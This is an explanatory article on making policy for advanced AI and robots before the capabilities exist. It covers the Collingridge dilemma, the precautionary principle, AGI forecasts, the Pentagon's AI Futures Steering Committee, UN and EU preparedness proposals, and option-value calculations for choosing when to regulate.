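# Policy for advanced robots and AI written before the capabilities exist

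## Background: making rules for machines that do not exist yet

In June 2011, Nevada enacted Assembly Bill 511, a law on self-driving cars, although no such car was on sale. Google, which had lobbied for the bill, had prototypes on public roads, each with an employee at the wheel ready to take over. The legislators defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive without a person's active intervention, and they told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for testing and licensing such vehicles. Driverless taxis did not open to the general public in the United States until 2020.

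Nevada's law is an example of anticipatory policy, which is a law, standard, plan or official body adopted for a capability nobody yet has. If the capability is still absent, the rule rests on forecasts and comparisons with other technologies, because there are no accident records or users to study. Sometimes the capability exists but few people use it. Humanoid robots, which have a roughly human body and work in places built for people, were at that stage in December 2026, so regulators had test results but little experience of ordinary use. In other cases the capability arrives after the rule, as driverless taxis did in Nevada, and people can compare the rule with the real machine to see what the drafters got wrong. AI has moved fast enough that any statement about which situation a rule is in needs a date.

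### AGI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Much of this policy concerns two capabilities whose names have no settled definition. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people at most cognitive work. Differences between definitions matter legally once a statute uses the term. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That is a harder test because the system has to do better than people and because much paid work is physical.

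Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds people across most cognitive work. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but developers define it in several ways. The size of that gap in ability matters to the argument for early rules. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. A system slightly better than the best specialists would be a different problem, but the word covers both unless the drafter of a rule specifies which is meant.

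There has also been an official American usage since 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". This usage has little to do with the other two. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), federal departments must, as far as the law permits, write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order gives the new term the definition of AI already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments for objectives people have set.

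The legal definition may still change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), and that period ended on 28 November. Only Congress can put a new definition into the statute, and Representative Ted Lieu of California has predicted that Congress will keep calling the technology AI and reserve the new term for frontier models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". California's governor has also ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Giella found that federal agencies had broadly complied with Trump's order, though the State and Energy departments' pages still used both terms. Some experts consider the new name more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

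Readers of American documents from this period therefore have to pay attention to spelling. Six days before the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two members of Congress wanted to outlaw superintelligence, written as one word and used in the older sense. The Department of Energy has since announced awards to advance the frontiers of "Super Intelligence" for science, using the two-word term to mean AI.

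Superintelligence, in the older sense, did not yet exist in December 2026. The strongest AI models could work as agents for long stretches, often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they were producing new results in research mathematics. Whether such a model counted as AGI depended on the definition. Robotics was further behind. Driverless taxis ran commercially in a number of cities, but humanoid robots mostly did narrow jobs in factories and warehouses and were far from the general-purpose helpers that some of the early rules were written for.

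### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why such rules are hard to time comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know the effects are coming and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the central passage: early on, when control is possible, too little is known about the harm to justify it, and by the time the harm is plain, control has become "costly and slow".

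*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why new technologies are hard to control. A young technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only once people use it widely and rearrange their work and habits around it. By then, some groups have an interest in keeping it. The benefits also tend to be concrete and immediate, and to go to particular people who can see them coming, while the harms are more often diffuse, delayed and shared by everybody. Uncertainty also biases policy towards optimism. The article draws here on work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, in which political pressure favours the optimistic estimate when nobody knows the sustainable catch, and overfishing follows despite laws against it.

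The past half-century shows that technology can be controlled, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that it cannot. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest example of the dilemma, yet the United States has had one large failure of a commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with a projected death toll of zero. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this to conditions that made control easier than usual: relatively few sites, technically competent operators, and layers of backup in equipment, procedures and training. Chernobyl lacked several of these conditions. About 35 people died there of trauma and acute radiation exposure, and projections add some 4,000 early deaths from cancer.

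Regulators have also done well when a technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. For example, millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, but the rules caught up because chemists understood the pollutants whatever engine they came from. The article states that catching up late is tolerable only if the damage in the meantime is reversible, a condition that matters a lot in arguments about AI.

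The hard cases in the same article are risks with a newly identified cause, risks that depend mainly on how people and politics respond to an invention, and capabilities that are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". General-purpose AI fits the last description fairly well. Humanoid robots raise both easier and harder problems. Engineers know what happens when a heavy machine falls on somebody, so a safety standard can address that before the robots are common. But laboratory tests can't settle in advance how a robot will affect a household that comes to rely on it, because that depends on how people behave.

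Collingridge also proposed remedies for his dilemma. Genus and Stirling list them and complain that many writers who cite the dilemma neglect them. One remedy is to keep several technical options open, so that a society never relies on a single technology; many small units leave more room to change course than a few very large ones with specialised and expensive infrastructure. Others are to choose technologies whose performance suffers little when somebody makes a mistake, to manage entrenchment before it sets in, and to make experts less dogmatic. The list as a whole favours decisions that people can correct later. Collingridge also thought that people may need only knowledge of a class of similar decisions to avoid the biggest mistakes, and they can have that before they know how a particular technology works in practice.

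People drafting rules for machines that do not exist yet do not have to predict the machines' effects correctly, as long as both the rules and the technology stay open to change.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, see the European Union's AI Act as a practical answer of this kind, early enough to prevent harm and flexible enough to leave room for innovation. They point to its regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system under official supervision before they sell it. Their historical examples are good evidence that regulation can work, but have little bearing on whether to regulate a machine before it exists. The United States tightened its drug law after thalidomide had caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. The risk of a fatal crash for airline passengers in the United States and Canada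 was 1 in 25,000 per flight in 1959, and in recent years it has been about 1 in 29 million in the United States and the EU, but the aviation authorities wrote their rules for aircraft that were already flying and sometimes crashed.

### Precaution and the pace of law

The precautionary principle is a way to deal with ignorance, the first half of the dilemma. It has a weak and a strong form, and people who argue about it often have different forms in mind.

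The usual text for the weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992 and which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives in full. Under Principle 15, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. *Precautions & nature* classes versions like this among those "to which no reasonable person could object". But they give little guidance. Principle 15 rules out one excuse for delay but leaves open which measure to adopt. Judging whether a measure is cost-effective also requires an estimate of its costs and effects, and such estimates are scarce for machines that do not exist.

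The strong form of the precautionary principle requires much more. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* cites two statements of it. Under the 1982 World Charter for Nature, an activity should not go ahead until people fully understand its potential adverse effects. The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, calls for precautions even without scientific proof of cause and effect, does not limit them to serious or irreversible harm, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under such a rule, an AI company would have to show that a system was safe before building it, when there was not yet a system to test.

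The best-known objection comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle should be rejected "because it leads in no direction at all". Every course of action carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them. Stopping a medical AI system protects some patients from its errors but leaves others without the cures it would have provided. The objection is strongest when the dangers on both sides are similar in kind. It is weaker when one side risks something permanent and the other risks a delay, and most people who want precaution about superintelligence believe that this is their situation. The principle cannot settle whether they are right, because that is a factual dispute.

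A separate complaint is that law is slow. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he describes it as technology outrunning "the speed of governance and regulation". Legislatures deadlock, agencies get stuck in their own procedures, and court cases take years. New products then fall under rules written for older ones, or under none. Marchant adds that regulators traditionally ask whether a product is safe and whether it works, while newer technologies also raise questions of privacy and autonomy.

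The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma need different solutions. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but early in a technology's development it still would not know what to regulate. Writing rules in advance addresses the delay, but legislators then know even less about the technology when they write them.

### The OECD's five elements

Governments that want to prepare early have an official guide, the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024). The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a body of mostly wealthy countries that compares and coordinates policy. Its framework covers synthetic biology, quantum technology and neurotechnology as well as AI, and aims at "getting ahead" of developments where older policy managed risks as they came up. It has five elements:

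1. Guiding values. Governments decide in open debate which values a technology should serve, and build them in from the setting of research agendas onwards.
2. Strategic intelligence. Officials scan for early signs of important technologies, judge how worrying each one is and how ripe for intervention, and then bring in outside experts and the public for a fuller assessment.
3. Stakeholder engagement. Researchers, companies and citizens take part early, with some care that vocal vested interests do not take over.
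4. Agile regulation. Regulators review their rules in cycles, experiment under supervision, and specify outcomes where evidence about methods is thin. Codes of conduct, technical standards and other non-binding instruments supplement the law.
5. International cooperation. Countries share evidence and work towards common principles and standards.

Science ministers welcomed the framework at a meeting in 2024, according to the OECD's *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*, and the OECD's *Steering AI's future* sorts existing AI initiatives under the same five headings. The framework is a sensible checklist of procedures, but none of its five elements fixes how much evidence should be enough for a government to act. The framework cites the release of generative AI, which took many by surprise, as proof that anticipation is necessary. That example is a little awkward for the OECD,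 which had adopted principles for AI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, without preventing the surprise.

### Early rules from 2007 to 2026

Governments had been writing rules of this kind for well over a decade before the framework appeared. The main episodes, with a few related measures, are these:

- 2007: South Korea announces a charter of robot ethics.
- 2011: Nevada enacts its law on self-driving cars.
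- 2014: The International Organization for Standardization publishes a safety standard for personal care robots.
- 2017: The European Parliament passes a resolution on civil law rules for robots.
- 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 2024: The European Union adopts the AI Act, and the OECD publishes its framework.
- 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order, and California enacts SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models.
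- 2026: Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose a ban on superintelligence, and Trump renames AI.

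## Forecasts, and the official bodies that turn them into plans

Most of the measures in that list started from somebody's view of when a machine would arrive, which people in AI policy call a timeline. A good timeline gives probabilities over a range of dates for a capability that the forecaster has defined, but ministers and legislators often hear only a single year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main forecasting methods for RAND, an American research organisation. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the prose, while the researchers directed the work and checked the citations.

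### How forecasters make a timeline

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a very large survey of AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. When the 2023 survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this 69-year gap to the time it takes to deploy a technology. But respondents were told in both cases to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, and a machine that can do every task can do every job, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording.

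AI researchers also know more about AI than about forecasting. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 older predictions and could not tell the experts' from the amateurs'. They found that forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they made the forecast.

Prediction platforms such as Metaculus pool the estimates of many volunteers and score them for accuracy. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A platform must be able to settle its questions, so it replaces "AGI" with a list of checkable tests. Such a list is usually easier to satisfy than the broader idea, which makes the forecast date earlier. These platforms do well on short, precise questions, but that skill may not carry over to distant and unprecedented events. In one tournament on existential risk, superforecasters (people with excellent records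 on geopolitical questions) and subject experts still disagreed substantially after months of structured argument.

Other forecasters base their models on computing power. The best-known example, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, estimates how much computation a human brain performs and infers how much would be needed to train a comparable AI system. It then projects hardware prices, budgets and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when somebody could afford the training run. Cotra's median was around 2050, and later analysts who put newer trends into similar models got dates around 2030.

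The weak point is the estimate of the brain's computation, which varies by orders of magnitude. If the amount of computation developers can afford grows by a factor *g* each year, an error by a factor *k* in this estimate shifts the forecast date by log *k* / log *g* years. Developers have increased the computation in their largest training runs four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, a thousandfold error shifts the date by about four years. If growth slowed to 40% a year, the same error would shift it by about 20 years. The model also assumes that a system with as much computation as a brain would be as capable as a brain, which nobody has shown.

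Forecasters can also extrapolate measured trends, which requires no comparison with the human brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the tasks take humans. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at nearly five hours. Three more doublings would bring it to about 40 hours, a working week. That would happen in the second half of 2027 if each doubling took seven months, or by the end of 2026 if each took four.

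The choice of a 50% success rate matters a great deal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. That is roughly a tenth of METR's figure from a few months before, so an official has to know which of the two a rule depends on. Extrapolation also assumes that the trend continues and that the test still measures the ability. Tests quickly stop being useful. MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, was meant to stay difficult for years, but scores rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, close to the level of human experts. Some of that rise may have come from memorization, since GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the questions in training.

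Scenarios are stories about how things might go, and their writers often attach no probabilities to them. Bengio and colleagues describe three paths to 2030, in which progress slows or stops, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates sharply because AI speeds up AI research. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a single path in detail through automated AI research. A detailed scenario can help test whether a plan would survive it, but people may mistake it for a prediction, especially when its title includes a year. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030.

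Sarma and colleagues consider specific dates the least reliable result of this work. They trust the general shift towards earlier dates more, because it appears in surveys, prediction platforms and computing models. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters read one another's work and, as the review says, share social networks and incentives.

### Forecasts made in 2026

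Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, shortened his forecast for AGI twice in 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with the Wall Street Journal. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. Two months later he said three to five years, give or take one, and by October he said two to three. The far end of his range moved from 2031 to 2029 in about six months. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. According to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, in which an AI system that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity.

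In the same interview, Hassabis said that legislating before people understand a technology almost inevitably produces the wrong rules, and that wrong rules are worse than none. So people who expect advanced AI soon don't necessarily have to support early legislation.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, sets a much lower bar. Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive things that people can typically do, but need not match Einstein. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that in November Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of what the European Union should do, uses a third definition and gives a wider range.

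| Forecaster and date | What is to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Negele and colleagues, December 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI by the platform's own tests | Median about 2033 |
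| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years; no probability |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

Averaging the rows would be a mistake, because they forecast different things. The two DeepMind founders might not disagree, since minimal AGI could arrive in 2027 and full AGI in 2029. In December 2026 no system met the demanding definitions in the table, but people could reasonably disagree about whether any met the less demanding ones.

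### Errors in both directions

Most early forecasts came true late or not at all. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Forecasts about machines that move have also tended to set dates that were too early, including South Korea's prediction of a robot in every household by 2020 and many companies' dates for driverless cars.

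Recent forecasts about AI software have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest behind, and AI experts were also too slow. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. Todd scored his own forecasts too, having argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and found that his numbers were also too slow. The boldest forecasts will also look better when they are scored over 18 months of fast progress. One of these, Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, is still open.

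Mathematics provides the clearest case, because people rarely dispute whether a proof exists. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts estimated the probability that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts said 81% and another quarter only 30%. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

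A 30% forecast is not refuted when the event happens. But spread evenly over 15 years, 30% is about 2.4% a year, and even the optimists' 81% is only about 10%. The proof came within roughly the first year, so it counts about four times as strongly for the optimists' view as for the sceptics', though the date would have surprised both groups. The question asked about AI, whereas a person guided this work. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), which sets the proof among several results from the same ten days, also points out that people still choose the problems and supply the first strategies. This human role is a reason to word forecasting questions carefully, but it does little to defend the slower forecasts, since few of those who said 30% expected even a joint proof in 2026.

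Forecasters in the same field have missed by decades in one period and by more than a decade in another, so a plan has to allow for both errors. This record doesn't show that progress will keep beating forecasts.

### What a single date hides

Suppose a dangerous capability has a 20% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within ten, and that a law takes three years to draft, pass and bring into force. Officials who plan for the median date can start in year seven and have the law ready in year ten, but in half of all cases the capability will have arrived by then. If they start today, the law is ready in year three and comes too late in only about 24% of cases, assuming the 30 percentage points between the two forecasts are spread evenly over years two to ten. Even then, the law cannot help in the 20% of cases where the capability arrives within two years. For those, officials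 would need something faster, such as powers they already hold, a rehearsed emergency plan or a bill drafted in advance.

Real forecasts also spread the probability over many years. The researchers whose median forecast was 2047 gave a 10% chance by 2027. A minister who heard only the median would have concluded that there were more than 20 years to prepare.

A single forecast date can also leave unclear which event it refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when it is used in ordinary products, and when it measurably affects the economy. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045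 could both be right. A rule against stealing a dangerous model has to be ready by the time the capability first exists, but a retraining programme can usually wait for signs that it is entering ordinary products or affecting the economy.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave a single-date forecast at the EU's annual budget conference in May 2025. She said that when governments negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that the Commission now expected this "already next year". In November 2025 a group of scientists asked her in an open letter to retract the statement. In response to a request for documents, the Commission had cited remarks by the heads of AI companies, which the signatories called marketing with no scientific basis.

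The first half of her comparison was fair enough, since Cotra's median in 2020 was also around 2050. The second half is hard to judge because "approach human reasoning" has no agreed test. In mathematical reasoning, results in 2026 supported her more than her critics probably expected, and by Todd's scoring the company leaders' forecasts were closer than most. But the critics were right about how the Commission handled its evidence. People who sell a product have an interest in what they say about it, so a government that repeats their claims should name them and look for independent evidence. The EU's budget also runs for seven years, so the officials planning the next one needed probabilities for the whole period, including the chance that progress would stall, and a forecast of "next year" didn't provide them.

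### The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

The United States Congress has ordered one official body to turn forecasts of AGI into plans. Senator Mike Rounds proposed it in a Senate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), as the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported in December 2025 that negotiators from both chambers had included such a committee in the annual defense act, under the broader name "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". The act became law on 18 December.

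The text is section 1535, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces. It names 13 officials. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff shares the chair with the deputy secretary of defense. The others are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary may add representatives of other parts of the department. The committee has six tasks:

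1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing", including systems that approach or achieve AGI.
2. Analyse where AI models and the technologies behind them are heading, over several time horizons.
3. Assess how adversaries may use AI, and whether they are pursuing AGI.
4. Work out how advanced AI would affect the department's networks, doctrine, training and commanders.
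5. Draw up a strategy for adoption and oversight, covering people's ability to override AI, the money and staff required, and measurable goals.
6. Study the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop defences.

Section 1535 defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the committee has to choose its own definition, and that choice can change the plan. In RAND exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. What counts as "more advanced than any existing" also changes as models improve. Models on sale in December 2026 are well beyond anything that existed when Congress passed the act, and the text does not specify whether the committee should still study them as future systems.

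The secretary had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. It must meet at least once every three months, and its report is due to Congress on 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part available to the public. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that this may allow only three or four meetings before the deadline. Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget. The members are already among the busiest people in the department, and Basumallik and colleagues expect them to be tempted to delegate the work to subordinates, who would write a report that satisfies the statute but leaves the difficult disagreements for later. They also see some hope, because senior committees have previously helped the Pentagon make progress on software and autonomous systems.

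As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that the secretary had set up the committee on time or that it had met, and no later announcement is known. This is weak evidence of failure, since the department has no duty to announce either event. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), published by Senator Jim Banks' office, reproduces a letter in which he asked the secretary, Pete Hegseth, for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Banks suggested that the committee study how well the Pentagon can predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release, and whether anyone would notice if China were close to AI that rapidly improves itself. These questions are more useful for planning than the date of AGI, because intelligence agencies can collect evidence on them now.

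The Pentagon has had a Responsible AI Working Council since 2021 to coordinate the safe use of AI, but its record is discouraging. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the council has no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026). Officials in four parts of the department told the auditors that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. By February 2026 the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts, as Oliverio (2026) also reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The council works at a lower level than the steering committee and deals with AI already in use, but its lapse suggests that a committee on machines that do not exist yet could easily lapse too. Hegseth's AI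 strategy of January 2026 adds to that risk by stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The committee's schedule also fits poorly with the forecasts, because a body meant to prepare for AGI could expire before the forecasts it studied have come true or failed. Its authority ends on 31 December 2027, the last day of the period in which Legg thinks minimal AGI is more likely than not, and about ten months before Hassabis's window opens. Section 1535 requires no further product from the committee after its January 2027 report, although the committee could use its last 11 months to revise the plan as new models appear.

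In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan proposed something more substantial in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered for the next defense act. His "AGI Preparedness Initiative" would sit under the chief digital and AI officer. At least half of its technical staff would need graduate-level training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and they would spend periods of 90 days or more at leading AI companies. They would run wargames, write response plans for the crises identified in them, and feed the results into the military's contingency plans within a year. The amendment also defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, and its examples include biological weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. These provisions cover what section 1535 leaves out. In November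 the Pentagon renamed the office that would have run the initiative the "Super Intelligence Office". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) describes this as a change of title with no change of mission.

### The UN and EU reports

An earlier UN report on AGI, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, appeared in May 2025. It came from an expert panel of the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents with no power to act on it. The futurist Jerome Glenn led the panel, whose members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The panel thought AGI could arrive within the decade and asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on it. The session would consider a global observatory to watch for AGI, a certification system, a framework convention, and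 a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. The observatory suits uncertain timelines best, since it would be useful whether AGI came early or late. A convention would need agreement among governments, which usually takes years, so it would probably not be in place if AGI came early.

In December 2025, Negele and colleagues proposed that the president of the European Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report". It would explain how Europe can gain economically from AGI and stay sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable. One lead author with technical credibility and the highest political standing would write it independently, with a small team of experts and money to commission outside work. The author would deliver it within about six months and present it to the European Council, where the heads of government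 meet.

This design avoids several of the Pentagon committee's weaknesses. The author and the team would have the time and resources for the job, and six months is less than half the time between the American act and its report. The design also includes a definition of AGI from the start and a request to state uncertainty openly. However, it imposes no legal duty on anybody. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which von der Leyen commissioned in much the same way, took about a year to write, and the Commission, the member states and the Parliament still had to decide on its recommendations.

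## Acting now or waiting: how the choice can be calculated

Even with good forecasts, a government has to choose between adopting a rule now and waiting until it knows more. Economists have analysed this choice since the 1970s, mostly for forests, lakes and the climate, and since 2023 some have applied the same methods to AI. Their calculations show which facts would affect whether a government should regulate a machine that does not exist, but they can't settle the question.

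### Option value

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. The idea comes from two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

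Suppose biologists will find out next year whether a forest is worth 100 or nothing, and the two are equally likely. The land would be worth 60 as farmland. The forest is worth 50 on average, so a planner who has to decide today clears it. If the planner can wait, they keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 100 and clear it otherwise, which gives an average of 80. Being able to wait is therefore worth 20, less whatever the farm would have earned in the meantime.

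*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) works through a partly hypothetical case about whether to develop land in the mountains of Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion for developing the land and less than $0.8 billion for preserving it. Even so, the chance to learn more about the plant was worth $328 million, so a planner should develop at once only if the immediate gain exceeded that amount. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* (environmental economists' name for the concept) points out that delay gains nothing if the missing information can never be obtained.

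In these examples the cautious choice is to leave the land alone, but with regulation the cautious choice is less obvious. If a rule is hard to repeal and makes companies spend money they will never recover, waiting preserves the option to regulate well later. But if the rule is easy to lift and the harm is permanent, early limits preserve the option to avoid the harm. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, analysed the second case for polluted lakes. If an authority controls pollution and then learns that the lake was safe, it can let the pollution resume. If it waits and the trout die out, it may never get them back, because another species may have taken their place. In general, the option value of acting now is the worth of later information to a government that has acted, minus its worth to one that has not, and it can be positive or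 negative.

Often both the rule and the harm are hard to reverse. Pindyck (2001) calculated an example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A policy that ends the emission of a pollutant costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. The damage is equally likely to be $10 or $30 per ton per year, and people will learn which in ten years. The policy's expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting ten years saves $1.330 billion in expected costs and adds $1.243 billion in expected damage, so waiting is slightly better. When Pindyck halved the rate at which the pollutant breaks down, the added damage rose to $1.492 billion and acting now was better.

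Making the policy easier to undo also favors acting now. With Pindyck's original numbers, acting now becomes the better choice if a government that repeals the policy after ten years can recover more than about three quarters of the policy's cost.

People on both sides of the AI debate appeal to uncertainty, and greater uncertainty can strengthen either case. When Pindyck widened the range of possible damage to between $0 and $40, he found a stronger case for waiting, because a government that had acted early would regret it more if the damage turned out to be zero. Saphores and Carr found that emissions should fall immediately when uncertainty about the pollution itself is large enough.

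### A worked case

The same reasoning applies to a rule for an AI system or robot that does not exist yet. The numbers here are illustrative, and the unit could be billions of dollars.

- *C* = 10 is the cost of the rule, including the benefits people lose because of it.
- *p* = 0.05 is the probability that the harm is real.
- *L* = 400 is the loss if the harm is real.
- *r* is the share of that loss that nobody can undo afterwards.
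- *e* is the share of the permanent part that an early rule would prevent.

A government that waits pays *C* only if the harm appears. It can then repair everything except the permanent part, so its expected total is *pC* + *prL*. A government that acts early pays *C* whatever happens but suffers less permanent harm, for an expected total of *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*rL*. Acting early is therefore better when

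*p* × *e* × *r* × *L* > *C* × (1 − *p*).

The left side is the permanent loss that an early rule can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected saving from not paying for an unneeded rule. With these numbers, the left side is 20 × *e* × *r* and the right side is 9.5, so acting early is better when *e* × *r* exceeds 0.475. If the early rule works perfectly, acting early is better when more than 47.5% of the harm is permanent. If the rule prevents half of the permanent harm, that threshold rises to 95%. If it prevents only 40%, acting early is never better, since *r* cannot be more than 1.

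Arguments for early rules usually focus on how large and how permanent the harm would be. The rule's effectiveness matters just as much in this formula, and it is probably low when the people writing the rule have never seen the machine.

The answer also changes quickly with *p*:

| Probability that the harm is real | Permanent share needed if the rule prevents all of it | Permanent share needed if the rule prevents half |
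|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never worth it | Never worth it |
| 5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 22.5% | 45% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
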